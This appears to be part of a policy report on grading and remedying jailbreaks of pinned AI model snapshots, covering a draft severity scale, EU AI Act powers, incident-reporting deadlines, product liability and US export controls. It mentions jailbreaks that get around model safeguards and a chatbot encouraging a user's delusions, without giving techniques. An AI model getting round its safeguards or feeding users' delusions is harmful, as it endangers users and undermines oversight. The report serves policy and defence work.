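Anthropic's page still called the scale an early draft in late November 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has also proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on November 10 that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble parts of Anthropic's draft.

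### What the scale leaves out

Anthropic designed the scale for hacking, and it would badly underrate faults that hurt a model's own users. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, for example, no attacker gains any ability, so *G* is 0 and the fault counts as "informational", even if it leads to a death. This would become a problem if governments or providers used the scale to decide which faults of any kind justify changing a pinned model.

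To rate harm to users, a provider would need different information, starting with how often the fault appears and how many people act on it. If a model gives a dangerous dose in one of every 100,000 answers about medicines and gets 2 million such questions a month, it gives 20 dangerous answers a month. The provider would also want to know who receives them, since a pharmacist might notice an error that a parent might miss.

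The rating also doesn't account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. CNAS partly covers this with its proposed test, which checks whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a long conversation or a long task that the model does on its own. CNAS also considers how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is and how widely available the method is.

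Software security has already faced this question. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modeled its proposal, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US agencies used the scores to set repair deadlines, even though the base score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The US government's cybersecurity agency has now replaced those deadlines with a method that considers each flaw's circumstances, according to Resilient Cyber.

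For a pinned model, the scale's most important omission is how each fix would affect customers. Its levels describe how dangerous a jailbreak is, but the right response depends on both.

Suppose a jailbreak creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each week of an attack causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a week. A new filter would block enough harmless requests to cost customers $20,000 a week, and withdrawing the model without notice would cost them $1 million a week while they found a replacement. The filter is worth its cost but the withdrawal isn't, even though the jailbreak is equally severe in both cases. If the weekly chance were 1 in 5,000, the expected harm would be $2 million a week, and withdrawing the model would be worth the cost if no filter worked.

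Nobody knows such probabilities accurately, and an estimate could easily be off by a factor of twenty. But the comparison shows why a provider can reasonably add a narrow filter on weak evidence and should want much stronger evidence before withdrawing a model overnight. It also suggests that a temporary withdrawal makes sense when the possible harm is very large and a working filter is only days away.

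### Who rates the fault

A provider that rates the severity of jailbreaks in its own models has an interest in rating them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. A written record of the danger might also help someone who later sues the provider.

Their proposed remedy starts with published criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. Researchers who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent specialist. A company could overrule the specialist only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. Eventually, an independent clearinghouse would rate the reports, tell every affected company and the government at the same time, and allow limited time for repairs before the researcher could publish. The authors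 support Anthropic's scale as a start and want similar ones for other kinds of catastrophic harm.

Resilient Cyber raises a similar concern about companies maintaining the scale that rates their own models, and would prefer that an independent security organization run it. It favors OWASP, a nonprofit developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author discloses having helped found that scoring project.

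Anthropic has opened its reporting program for Fable 5's hacking safeguards to everyone, without a confidentiality agreement, but its program for weapons jailbreaks is much more closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure explains the difference better than the size of the risk does. The open program may still leave reports unanswered. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a security researcher's allegation that a jailbreak of Anthropic's models still worked and that the company wasn't answering emails. The researcher had described several ways around the company's safeguards in July.

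Anthropic has promised to monitor key reporting channels around the clock and to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It did not name a deadline for confirming severity, the step it had disputed with the government.

### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has a clearer procedure. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to:

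- comply with the basic obligations for such models;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The condition about serious concern applies only to requests to reduce a risk. For a withdrawal, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", which gives the Commission considerable discretion.

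The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. After a case like Fable 5's, the provider could offer to block the reported technique with a filter and keep the filter up to date, and the pinned weights could stay in service.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, so the oldest snapshots come under the full rules last. OpenAI plans to shut down its remaining GPT-4o snapshots by then.

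Customers also have a small role. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain to the EU's AI Office about a breach of the Act. It could complain about missing safeguards, but it has no right under the Act to keep a particular snapshot.

### Incidents and model changes under the EU code

Providers of the most capable models can show that they meet the Act's safety duties by following its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, which requires each signatory to write a framework describing how it will assess and limit severe risks. The nonprofit METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published an example framework for a hypothetical developer.

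The code sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office after a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

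The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. These rules cover some of the harms that Anthropic's scale leaves out, such as a death or serious psychological injury involving a chatbot. But a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm generally isn't a serious incident, however dangerous it looks. Anthropic would probably not have had to report Amazon's finding under these rules.

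A filter can't replace an incident report, but the company can describe the filter in the report as its corrective measure. The code lists several possible safety measures, including filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to behave more safely, restricting access to it and, if the risk remains unacceptable, withdrawing it.

The code sometimes makes retraining slower than filtering. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. If a deliberate change to the model materially undermines that explanation, the company has to repeat the risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. A narrow safety patch might not undermine the explanation that much, but the company has to establish that it doesn't. A filter that only blocks more requests is unlikely to make the model more dangerous, so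 adding one should rarely trigger a new assessment, though loosening a filter could.

### Liability for missing safety updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides for compensation after somebody is hurt. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data.

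A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defense if the defect comes from a lack of software updates "necessary to maintain safety" and the manufacturer was in a position to supply them. A manufacturer that withholds a necessary update therefore risks liability, though the directive doesn't itself require anyone to issue updates.

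Suppose an attacker finds a new way to make a companion app urge its users to harm themselves. The app runs on a pinned snapshot, and the model's provider could block the attack with a filter but does nothing for six months. An injured user could argue that the missing filter made the product defective. The app's developer might be liable as the product's manufacturer, and the provider as the manufacturer of a defective component. Courts have not yet decided how product liability applies to rented models.

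A provider might reply that it released a safer snapshot and the developer refused to switch to it. The directive gives this reply some support, because a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, and manufacturers aren't responsible for updates an owner fails to install. But those rules suit software on a customer's own computer better than a model on the provider's machines. The provider can filter or retire the old snapshot without anyone installing anything, so it would struggle to argue that the fix was beyond its control.

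A filter update would meet the need for a safety update only if it prevented the harm. It might block a recognizable attack but not a wrong drug dose.

The December date also gives providers a reason not to retrain old snapshots. Snapshots already on the market generally stay under the older liability rules, but a substantially modified one can count as a new product. Retraining an old snapshot under its existing name might therefore bring it under the stricter directive.

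Businesses can't claim under the directive for disruption to their work. If a hasty fix breaks the insurance firm's claims tool, the firm has to rely on its contract with the provider. The directive therefore gives providers an incentive to fix dangerous faults but none to avoid breaking customers' products.

### What the US government can do

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could remove a model within hours, but it used export controls, which are poorly suited to safety faults. They determine who may receive a technology, and an order that excludes foreigners doesn't specify what the provider must repair. Fable 5 went offline worldwide only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans. A provider that checked its users' nationality could have obeyed the same order and left the jailbreak available to every American.

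The controls still gave the government a strong bargaining position, and Anthropic trained the new filter while they were in force. It also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its strongest models, notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and share new safeguards for testing. These commitments are voluntary and include no fixed deadline for repairing a fault.

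Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency create a permanent procedure for jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce a reported attack, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity before choosing a response, which could range from a patch or identity checks to cutting off public access. In June, testing other models first would have addressed Anthropic's main objection before any customer lost access.

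State law adds reporting duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As in the EU, a jailbreak that has caused no harm usually won't count as a reportable incident. US courts can also award damages, which the plaintiffs in the GPT-4o lawsuits are seeking, but a lawsuit takes far longer than an export control order.

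| Power or duty | Could a filter update satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| EU request to reduce a systemic risk | Yes, if it reduces the risk enough |
| EU request to withdraw or recall a model | No, though offering one earlier might avoid the request |
| Incident reports under the EU code or California law | No, the report is still due |
| EU liability for missing safety updates | Yes for harm that a filter can block; no for answers that need correcting |
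| US export controls | Not by itself; the government has to lift the controls, as it did for Fable 5 |

None of these rules entitles a customer to keep a snapshot while a provider disputes an order. A company that can't go 19 days without its model has to prepare for that itself, for example by testing another provider's model.
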